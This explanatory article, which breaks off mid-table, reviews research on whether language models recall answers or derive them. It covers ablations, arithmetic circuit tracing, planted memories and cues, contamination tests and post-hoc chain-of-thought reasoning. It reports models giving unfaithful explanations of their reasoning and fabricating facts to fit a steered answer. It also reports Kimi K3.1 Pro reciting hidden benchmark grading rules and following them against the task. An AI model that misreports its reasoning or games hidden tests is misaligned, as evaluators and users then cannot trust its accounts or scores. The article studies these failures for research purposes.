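If recall and derivation used different parts of a model, it should be possible to disable one and keep the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried this in October 2025 with 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They measured the activity of each layer, attention head and feed-forward unit, and classified 239 attention heads as specialised for recall and 219 as specialised for reasoning. (Other researchers have linked attention heads to competition between remembered answers and written reasoning.)

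Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 14% on reasoning questions and 3% on recall questions. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered accuracy by about 2% on each. This is a better design than a probe because it intervenes on the model, disables each set of components in turn and includes a random control. However, the test is very small, and a fall of 15 percentage points would amount to four or five questions.

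The details of Fartale and colleagues' paper are less convincing than its main claim. Their abstract refers to three model families, but they describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They summarise the pattern as recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, but their list of consistently specialised layers has 15 for recall, spread from layer 3 to layer 25, and only three for reasoning (layers 1, 2 and 18).

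The reasoning questions are also a mixed group. Some ask the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences, which would be hard to do from memory. Others tell the model that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and then ask which continent Paris is in. A model could easily recall that Paris is in Europe. The interventions show that some components matter more for one group of questions than for the other, but the model may not be recalling the answers to one group and deriving the answers to the other.

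### How a model adds two numbers

Tracing how a model reaches a single answer avoids the problem of question types. Anthropic did this in 2025 for 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without written steps. One pathway estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60, getting a total near 92. Another found the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, getting a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

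The last-digit step works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but the answer as a whole still counts as derived. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had seen inside the model.

The trace alone is only a hypothesis about what causes the answer, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal features. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The last digit changed as the proposed calculation required, which a stored association between the journal volume and its year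 would not explain.

Researchers have found similar mechanisms in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and that these representations play a causal role in addition and subtraction. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a part of layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers using a set of circles. Each circle represents the remainder after dividing by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. For 6 + 8, those remainders are 0, 4 and 4, which match the remainders for 14.

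The same part of the model handles dates. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers changed the sum inside the model, the month changed too, but they had to enlarge the signal to many times its natural size, and they describe their account as incomplete. Still, one mechanism that serves numbers, days and months looks much more like a procedure than a collection of stored answers.

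That seems to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a unit that responds to one range of results could be a small part of a larger calculation. Merullo and colleagues cite the same disagreement as a reason they are unsure why their edit impaired arithmetic so much.

Tracing gives the most direct evidence of how a model reached a particular answer, but it is slow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of only tens of words, and a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands.

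## When a remembered answer competes with written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Sometimes the answer does depend on it. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that two large models scored 0% on the 2025 AIME when they had to answer without any reasoning. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that written reasoning consistently improved the answers of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

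A model can arrive at an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning, and the text can look the same as when the steps produce the answer.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from 2024 on questions with two possible answers. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began its chain of thought. The probes were almost perfect when the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history (AUCs of at least 0.988) and weaker on logical deduction (AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88). Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

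Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. This changed the answer more often than random pushes of the same size did, and the models often made up facts to fit the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But in a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers.

A model that has an answer before it writes out any steps may have derived it silently rather than recalled it. To test whether memory in particular can override written reasoning, researchers have to know what the model remembers, and one way to be sure is to plant the memory themselves.

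### Planting a memory and a misleading cue

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, did this with 11 open-weight reasoning models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. They illustrate the conflict with a question that asks for the name of a stretch of computer memory set aside for data such as a string of characters. A model might recall "stack" while its written reasoning arrives at "buffer", the right answer.

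Their main questions were multiple-choice, from MMLU and three sets of science questions. For each model they kept only the questions it had originally answered correctly. They then interfered with the model in two ways:

- To plant a memory, they fine-tuned the model to give a wrong answer to a particular question, choosing the wrong option that the model had considered most probable. They then asked the question again and let the model write a new chain of thought.
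- To plant a cue, they took the model's original chain of thought, added a line such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B", and had the model continue from there.

The memory success rate (T-PSR in the paper) is the share of questions on which the model gives the planted answer, and the cue success rate (R-PSR) is the share on which it gives the answer in the cue. Wang and colleagues also applied both changes together, sometimes with the same wrong answer and sometimes with two different ones.

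Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 400 short-answer questions, using four of the models. The table gives the results as percentages. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they class the other two as trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Memory alone | Cue alone | Both, same answer | In conflict, followed memory | In conflict, followed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
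| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 18.1 | 45.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 55.2 | 12.1 |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5 | 35.2 | 43.1 | 18.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 9.3 | 27.7 |

Both memory and written text could change the answer in every model. The two together had more effect than either alone, which we would expect even if they worked separately. When they conflicted, three of the four models followed the written text more often than the memory.

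R1-Qwen-7B was the exception, but not in every test. In a separate multiple-choice test with conflicting answers, it followed the cue 76.2% of the time and the memory only 5.9%. So the balance between memory and written reasoning must depend heavily on the questions or the test setup, and can't be a fixed property of a model.

### Subject, size and training

In the multiple-choice tests, both success rates were lower for mathematics and logic than for other subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that models work out answers to mathematical questions instead of remembering them. That is plausible, but their mathematics and logic group includes MMLU's questions on logical fallacies, which Nwadike and colleagues say a model can often answer by recalling a definition.

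Larger models had lower success rates of both kinds. They were also less likely to justify a planted answer. Wang and colleagues measured justification as the share of all questions on which the model gave the planted answer and its chain of thought also concluded with it. In one example, R1-Qwen-7B at first correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the mitochondrial matrix. After the fine-tuning, it wrote several paragraphs arguing that the cycle takes place in the space between the mitochondrion's two membranes.

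It is hard to tell whether this is justification after the fact, because the fine-tuning may instead have taught the model a false fact about the Krebs cycle, which it recalled partway through its reasoning and used to choose an answer. In that case the answer would depend on the written steps, even though one was a false memory. The measure counts both this case and justification after the fact.

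Distilled models had higher rates than the others on all three measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches models to memorise answers, while reinforcement learning leads them to develop more general methods. But the two groups also differ in their base models and training data, and the labels are imprecise. For example, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 describes its smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, as distilled from larger ones.

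Comparing a single model before and after reinforcement learning is fairer. When Wang and colleagues trained R1-Llama-8B this way and then gave it conflicting answers, it followed both the planted memory (26.2% of the time, down from 38.1%) and the cue (25.9%, down from 37.8%) less often. R1-Qwen-7B also followed the cue less often after training, but it followed the planted memory more often (23.1%, up from 5.9%). Only one of the two models therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning makes models rely less on memory.

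### Whether a planted memory is like a natural one

When Wang and colleagues made a model answer without a chain of thought, it gave the planted answer between 87.5% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject. The much lower rates in the table come from different questions, but they suggest that writing out reasoning often overrides a planted answer.

The model's natural memories of these answers may be much weaker than the planted ones. To check that the fine-tuning had not damaged anything else, Wang and colleagues planted wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions and tested the model on other subjects. Its accuracy hardly changed. But before the fine-tuning, it had scored only 26.1% without a chain of thought, about what guessing would give, and 71.3% with one. If the model had stored many of the correct answers in a form it could produce straight away, it should have done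 better than chance without a chain of thought. The planted answers may therefore have competed with written reasoning much more strongly than the model's natural memories do.

Natural and planted memories also form differently. A model usually learns a fact from many documents, along with related facts that support it. The planted answers came from eight rounds of training on one question with one wrong answer, and they contradicted what else the model had learned. That could make them easier to override than natural memories, so the bias could run in either direction.

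Natural memories often survive rewording of the question, and Wang and colleagues report that planted ones do too. But their published rates for reworded questions are identical to those for the original questions in all 11 subject groups and datasets. Separate measurements would almost certainly differ somewhere, so this is probably a copying error.

The experiment shows that a memory can determine the final answer even when the model writes a chain of thought, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with the memories models acquire in ordinary training.

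### Good reasoning or just confidence

Wang and colleagues introduce the cue success rate as a measure of how much written reasoning influences the answer, so a low rate should mean that the reasoning has little influence. But they interpret low rates in mathematics and in larger models as a sign that the models rely on their own reasoning and are hard to mislead.

A model might ignore an answer suggested by a "reliable expert" for at least two reasons. It may have worked through the problem and found good reason to reject the suggestion, or it may have recalled an answer so firmly that nothing in the text could change it. The suggestion is also an appeal to authority, which a model can dismiss without using any of the earlier steps.

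Giving in to misleading text is just as ambiguous, because a model may do so even when it can answer without written reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' study, replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their written reasoning. Yet on questions about anachronisms, which the models could answer without written reasoning, replacing the chain of thought with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

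According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models give the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly when they start with a strong belief. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), swapping a name in the explanation given to a model changed only 2% of its final answers on one set of questions, but 34% of judgments about whether the answer had support. An answer that stays the same may therefore come from sound reasoning, firm recall or information elsewhere in the prompt.

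### Training a model to forget its shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy for reliance on memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards recalled and derived answers alike, so recall can reduce the credit that derivation receives. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, deriving the correct answer in two and getting the other six wrong. Under the scoring rule described earlier for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each correct attempt scores about +1.73. If the model had instead recalled the correct answer in four of those six, every correct attempt, derived or recalled, would score about +0.58.

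FARL (forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning) adds an unlearning step after each round of reinforcement learning. This step makes the model less likely than a saved copy of itself to respond immediately with the stored answer. The aim is to force the model to derive the answer.

They trained R1-Llama-8B on MMLU's mathematics questions in several ways. The two middle columns below come from tests where the planted memory and the cue pointed to different answers. All figures are percentages.

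| Training | Followed the cue | Followed the memory | Accuracy in mathematics | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 39.2 | 31.1 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| FARL | 19.7 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 75.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 22.8% in mathematics is relative to the untrained model's score and equals 16.6 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 14.4 of those points, and the unlearning step adds the other 2.2. In other subjects, the unlearning step adds 1.2 points.

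With R1-Qwen-7B, FARL did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics (92.4% against 93.2%) and slightly better elsewhere (72.4% against 71.2%). Wang and colleagues report that FARL cut the combined success rate of memory and cue by 60.4%, but the rate fell by about 40%, from 82.1% to 49.6%. The memory success rate rose from 5.9% to 20.1%, even though FARL is meant to suppress memory, but it was a little lower than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

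FARL's extra gains are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare FARL with a version that unlearned unrelated answers, so they can't be sure that forgetting the stored answers caused the improvement.

### Showing the model the answer

Another approach is to put the answer in the prompt and see how much the model depends on it. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 158 Chinese puzzles that look like familiar ones but have a twist. One asks how many corners a square has after losing a side. When the answer wasn't in the prompt, models tended to say five, presumably because the familiar puzzle removes a corner.

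They tested ten models, but could use the written reasoning of only five. Their published averages mix the two groups, so the table gives averages for just those five models. The reasoning in the middle rows is what each model wrote after seeing the correct answer.

| What the prompt added to the puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that included the answer | 77.0% |
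| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that gave the answer away | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that models' memory is anchored mainly to answers and that much of the models' apparent reasoning may be after-the-fact justification. A model that copies an answer from the prompt isn't recalling it from its weights, and trusting an answer that the user supplies is often sensible. The reasoning also raised accuracy by almost 18 points even without the sentences that revealed the answer.

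Models were 56.6% accurate when given the correct answer with reasoning for a different puzzle, and 41.4% accurate when given a wrong answer with the correct reasoning. The answer had more influence, but models given the correct reasoning and a wrong answer still did better than they did with no help.

In another test, models received the correct answer along with a false warning that it was wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored 7.2%, far below its 25.9% with no help, so the warning evidently steered it away from the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51.3%.

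The ten models rarely mentioned the supplied answer. On average, 19.75% of responses cited it, with individual models ranging from 7% to 40%. A chain of thought can therefore look like an independent derivation even when the model was given the answer.

### Yes to both questions

Models also justify answers after the fact when the prompt contains no planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, but models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, giving a plausible argument each time.

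In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses, one of which gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time the reason given was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

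The full test used 4,834 pairs about the locations of places, the release dates of films, the lengths of books and similar facts. Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least five points across all comparisons of that kind.
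- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54%. Reasoning models mostly did much better, with rates of 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for thinking. With a much longer allowance, Sonnet's rate rose to 0.25%, partly because it more often answered questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

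Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity could explain some of the lowest rates. All the tested models date from 2024 or 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

These contradictions may still come from recall. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. For the typical model, 52% of the contradictory pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. In another 18%, the model changed its argument but not its facts, which different recall can't explain. They also found signs of the lean towards yes or no in the models' activations before the reasoning began. In these cases, the model may start from a habit of answering a certain type of question with yes or no, rather than from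 a remembered answer to the question itself.

The same paper includes an example from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and wrote that it had ruled out every larger n by careful examination. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but its written steps did not prove it.

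Claude might have recalled that answer from a published solution. But Arcuschin and colleagues found similar leaps in answers to the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. They checked 17 cases by hand and confirmed 14. In those cases the models had probably guessed the general answer from a few small examples, or worked it out without writing down how.

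## Deciding whether a particular answer was recalled or derived

When a written solution has a gap, as Claude's Putnam solutions did, a reader can't tell whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out without writing down the steps. Testers can learn more by changing the prompt and asking again. Researchers designed most of these tests to audit whole benchmarks, where a few misjudged questions hardly matter, but the tests are less reliable for judging a single answer.

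### Completing the question from its opening

The test for verbatim memorisation also works on benchmark questions: testers check whether a model can finish a question from its opening. In *Reasoning or Memorization? Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination* (2025), Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 54.6% of them word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B finished 3.8%. Qwen finished none of the problems in a newer set.

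A match is evidence that the model has stored the question, but the model may still derive the answer. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, including the 2²⁴, and then wrote a solution ending in the correct answer, 7. It almost certainly recalled the question, but it could have derived the 7 by counting the divisors of 24 greater than 1.

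Some endings are also easy to predict. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the test on seven open-weight models, counting a completion as a match if it was similar enough to the original. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched 31.5% of MATH-500 problems when eight words or fewer were missing, but 5.5% when at least 25 were missing. Anand also tested the models on the 2026 AIME, which took place after all seven were released. The models produced the exact ending 6.2% of the time when given 80% of each problem, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m + n". They never produced the exact ending when given 60% or less.

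Anand therefore recommends giving the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and checking whether other model families can complete the same text. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of matches fell from 22.6% to 11.4% after discounting problems that other families could also complete.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the question. One of DeepSeek's distilled models was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly. Anand suggests that it may have lost the ability to recite while keeping the benefit of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests on a deliberately contaminated Llama model. The completion test detected the contamination with an AUC of only 0.56, and 0.53 after further reinforcement learning. Another detector's AUC fell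 from 0.87 to 0.55. A model may also refuse to continue the text. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused about 95% of such prompts and GPT-5 mini refused nearly all of them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stronger version of the test for base models. The researchers gave a model some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmark and their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

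The prompt contained none of those questions, so predictable endings are a much less likely explanation. But many companies don't release their base models. A model that can recite a solution may also be able to write its own. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, so 3.7% is best read as a lower limit on what it could have scored without the leak.

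### Searching the training data

For the few models with public training data, testers can search that data for the question. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes overlapping 50-character strings from a question and counts how many appear in the data. It labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% do and "clean" if fewer than 20% do. It searches for the question rather than the answer because an answer may be just a number that appears in many unrelated texts.

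A match shows that the question could have been in the model's training data, but not that the model memorised it. Anand found 15-word extracts from 183 of 346 MATH-500 problems in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 was no better at completing the text of the more exposed problems. It matched the original text for 1 of the 28 problems whose extracts appeared in a large collection of web text, and for 16 of the 163 whose extracts were not found. The comparison is rough because Olmo 3 had different training data, from which its developers had removed some benchmark questions.

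Finding no match in the training data is even weaker evidence, because the data may contain the same problem in different words. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a program in Olmo 3's training data that does this with different names and a different method. Together, all the standard filters they tried removed only 10.9% of such duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

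### Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on questions published after that date than on earlier ones, it may have seen the earlier ones in training. This comparison needs many dated questions and a trustworthy cutoff, and it gives only an average for each period. For a single answer, it can only change how likely recall seems before any other test.

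Even the average depends on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions based on papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. On this task, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff. In a separate test, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on programming problems from after their cutoffs, but this pattern disappeared when o4-mini rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

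A missing drop therefore doesn't rule out contamination. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. They used influence functions, as Ruis and colleagues did with Cohere's models, to rank 10,000 documents for each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini. A drop can also occur without contamination, because later questions may be harder or depend on later events.

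### Changing one number

A more direct test is to change a number in the question so that the correct answer changes, because a model that is recalling the answer may still give the old one. This test requires a question with a suitable number and a reliable way to calculate the new answer.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, published in January 2026, applied this test to models answering without a chain of thought. The researchers used three Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They closed each model's reasoning trace before it could write anything there. For each model, they kept the problems it got right at least once in ten attempts. In one version of each problem, they changed a single number, usually by 1 or 2. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem but kept every number.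 The table gives the results for English.

| Model size (parameters) | Old answer returned, no reasoning | Old answer returned, with reasoning | Reworded problem correct, no reasoning | Reworded problem correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

In most languages, models that could not reason in writing gave the original problem's answer to roughly 30% of the edited problems at least once in ten attempts. For the smallest model in Swahili, the figure was 52%. These rates overstate how often the models recalled a stored answer. A check with Gemini suggested that about 10% of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged. Changing a number slightly also often changes the answer only slightly, so a model making rough guesses could give the original answer by luck, especially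 over ten attempts.

### How much a returning answer tells us

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is equally likely to have recalled or derived an answer. If we then change one number in the question, the model repeats its old answer in 60% of the cases where it had recalled it and 2% of the cases where it had derived it. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 of each kind, it repeats 300 recalled answers and 10 derived ones. A repeated answer therefore raises the probability of recall from 50% to 300/310, or about 97%.

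If the old answer doesn't return, 200 recalled cases and 490 derived ones remain, so the probability of recall falls only to 200/690, or about 29%. The old answer's return is stronger evidence than its absence because a model that derives its answers hardly ever produces the old one, while a model that recalls them often fails to produce it too. The edit may stop the question from triggering the stored answer, so that the model has to guess or calculate. For the same reason, the rate of about 30% in the January 2026 study is not an upper limit on recall, although the paper treats it as one.

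The answer the model gives instead also matters. Suppose it gives the correct new answer in 80% of derived cases and 10% of recalled ones.

| Answer after the edit | Originally recalled | Originally derived | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Correct new answer | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| Some other wrong answer | 150 | 90 | 63% |

The 29% was an average of two quite different cases. A correct new answer is fairly good evidence of derivation, while a new wrong answer is, on these figures, slight evidence of recall.

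Careless edits weaken the test because they can leave the correct answer unchanged. If 10% of edits do this, and models always get those right, seeing the old answer raises the probability of recall only to about 84%. More edits help, but similar ones add less evidence, because an association that one edit fails to trigger will probably not respond to the others either. If the old answer never returned after three independent edits, the probability of recall would fall to 6%. With similar edits, it would probably fall less.

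### Rewording the question

The rewording test requires only a new version of the question with the same answer. If the model gets the new version wrong, it may have depended on the familiar wording, but a correct answer doesn't rule out recall.

In the January 2026 study, the models got 70% to 86% of the reworded English problems right without written reasoning. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the models weren't matching the surface wording of the questions. The failures are harder to interpret, because the researchers had chosen problems that a model might have solved only once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it could easily fail a second round even with the original wording. The study doesn't report a second round with that wording.

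*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also from 2026, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and two rewritten versions of each. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions, and 54.5% on a version that described people and things instead of naming them. On the reworded questions, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.1% to 63.5% and Qwen3-235B from 83.3% to 69.8%. GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, improved.

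The paper attributes the falls in score to reliance on familiar wording, but there are several reasons to doubt this. When a question describes a thing instead of naming it, the model has the extra step of working out what the description refers to. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong with its setup. The paper also gives the average score on the original questions as 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another, so the fall on the third version is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

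### Deleting information that the answer requires

If a question no longer contains the information that determines its answer, a model that still answers correctly must have guessed or found the information elsewhere. Mingqi Wu and colleagues ran a crude test of this by shortening problems. Given only the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newer problems, Qwen correctly answered 2.0%. Memory must have contributed to its MATH-500 result, though Qwen may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it.

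In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made smaller deletions in 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, which the solver uses to translate other sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, for example, *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example sentence, and two questions need it. For each puzzle, they deleted the example that the most questions depended on in this way. In 46 puzzles, this removed a word that at least one question needed. They also made a version of each puzzle with a randomly chosen example missing.

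The researchers told three models to use only the information in the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if there wasn't enough. After the targeted deletions, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 42.5% to 40.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 31.3% to 29.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 73.0% to 66.2%. Across all 106 altered puzzles, the deletions led Claude to abstain 21 times, Gemini twice and GPT-5.4 never. The researchers also asked Gemini whether each altered puzzle could still be solved. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well as before after a deletion that it had judged to make the puzzle unsolvable. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%.

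Majmudar and Filatova do not claim this shows memorisation. A deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions, so the total can stay the same even if the model gets those wrong. Each model also tried each version only once, so some scores would rise by chance. And a model might know some Cherokee, or work out a missing word from a related form in another example.

To judge a single answer, testers should look only at the questions with information removed. A correct translation using *hoti* would suggest that the model supplied that word from memory, though it could have derived the rest of the sentence. The zeros problem allows a cleaner test. If a tester asks how many zeros the factorial of a certain number ends in, without giving the number, and the model answers 24, it has very probably recalled the answer for the factorial of 100.

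### Demanding an answer with no written reasoning

This test requires control over the model's chain of thought, which open-weight models usually allow. In the January 2026 study, models given an empty trace solved around 20% of the school problems on a single attempt in several widely used languages. Those answers did not depend on written steps, but the models could have either recalled them or derived them silently. Ward and colleagues' timing results suggest that silent derivation is possible.

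Failure is somewhat more informative, because a model that has firmly stored an answer should be able to give it immediately. On AIME problems, the models in the study rarely reached the right answer until they had written out much of their reasoning. This is some evidence that they couldn't readily recall the answers, although a model trained to reason at length may also do badly just because the format is unfamiliar.

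The restriction can also change how the model answers. In the study, models gave old answers less often when they could write out their reasoning. In this test, a model might therefore recall an answer that it would normally derive, so the result applies only to answers given under the same conditions.

### Asking again, or asking the model how it did it

Repeating a question is a poor test of whether the model reasoned its way to the answer, because a recalled answer can also be consistent. A model that strongly associates factorials and zeros with 24 may give 24 for 137! every time, because that answer is so probable that random sampling almost never picks another. A model that derives its answer may be less consistent, since an error in any written step can change the result. Repetition is still useful for measuring how often the model solves the original question.

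Asking the model how it got the answer is not much better. Its explanation is also predicted text and may not match the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 in an addition it had done another way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a newer example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark that grades AI agents with hidden tests. Researchers prompted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received. On 34 of 66 tasks, an automatic judge found that the list included rules from the hidden tests that were not in the instructions. For the earlier Kimi K3, the judge found such rules on six tasks.

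One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range for each of the four voices. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so the model may not have memorised the test, but either way it was wrong about where the ranges came from.

### Combining the tests

The strongest case for recall combines evidence that a model has stored a question with evidence that it gives the stored answer even when the details no longer support it. A tester could proceed as follows, keeping the same model and settings throughout:

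1. Ask the original question many times to find out how often the model gets it right.
2. Have the model complete the question from no more than 60% of its text, and check whether other families of models can do the same.
3. Delete a detail that determines the answer, and check whether the answer still appears.
4. Change that detail in several ways, calculating each new answer first, and check whether the old answer returns.
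5. Reword the original, to check that the model doesn't fail after any change at all.

If the model completes the text, answers without being given the crucial detail and repeats the old answer after several edits, recall is by far the best explanation. Completing the text is not enough evidence on its own. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Gemini 3.1 Pro recited many riddles but still solved most of the altered ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes stronger evidence of recall from an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules in 23.3% of its attempts and kept following such a rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

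The best evidence for derivation is a run of correct answers to unusual variants of a problem. A model that gives 593 zeros at the end of 2,381!, 48 at the end of 100! in base 12, and the right number for several other cases can almost certainly derive answers of this kind. It may still have recalled the 24 for 100!, because a model that has learned the method may also have memorised the famous answer. Recall and derivation both give 24, so only evidence from inside the model could show which it used.

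## How often equivalent questions get different answers

A model that correctly counts the zeros at the end of 100! may give a different number when asked the same question in different words. Researchers measure how often this happens by testing models on families of related questions. Their main results range from almost no effect to conflicting answers in nearly half of the families, partly because the researchers count different things.

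### Four ways to score a question family

The table gives invented answers from a model to four questions about final zeros. Each question comes in five versions that share one correct answer.

| Number | Correct answer | Version 1 (original) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
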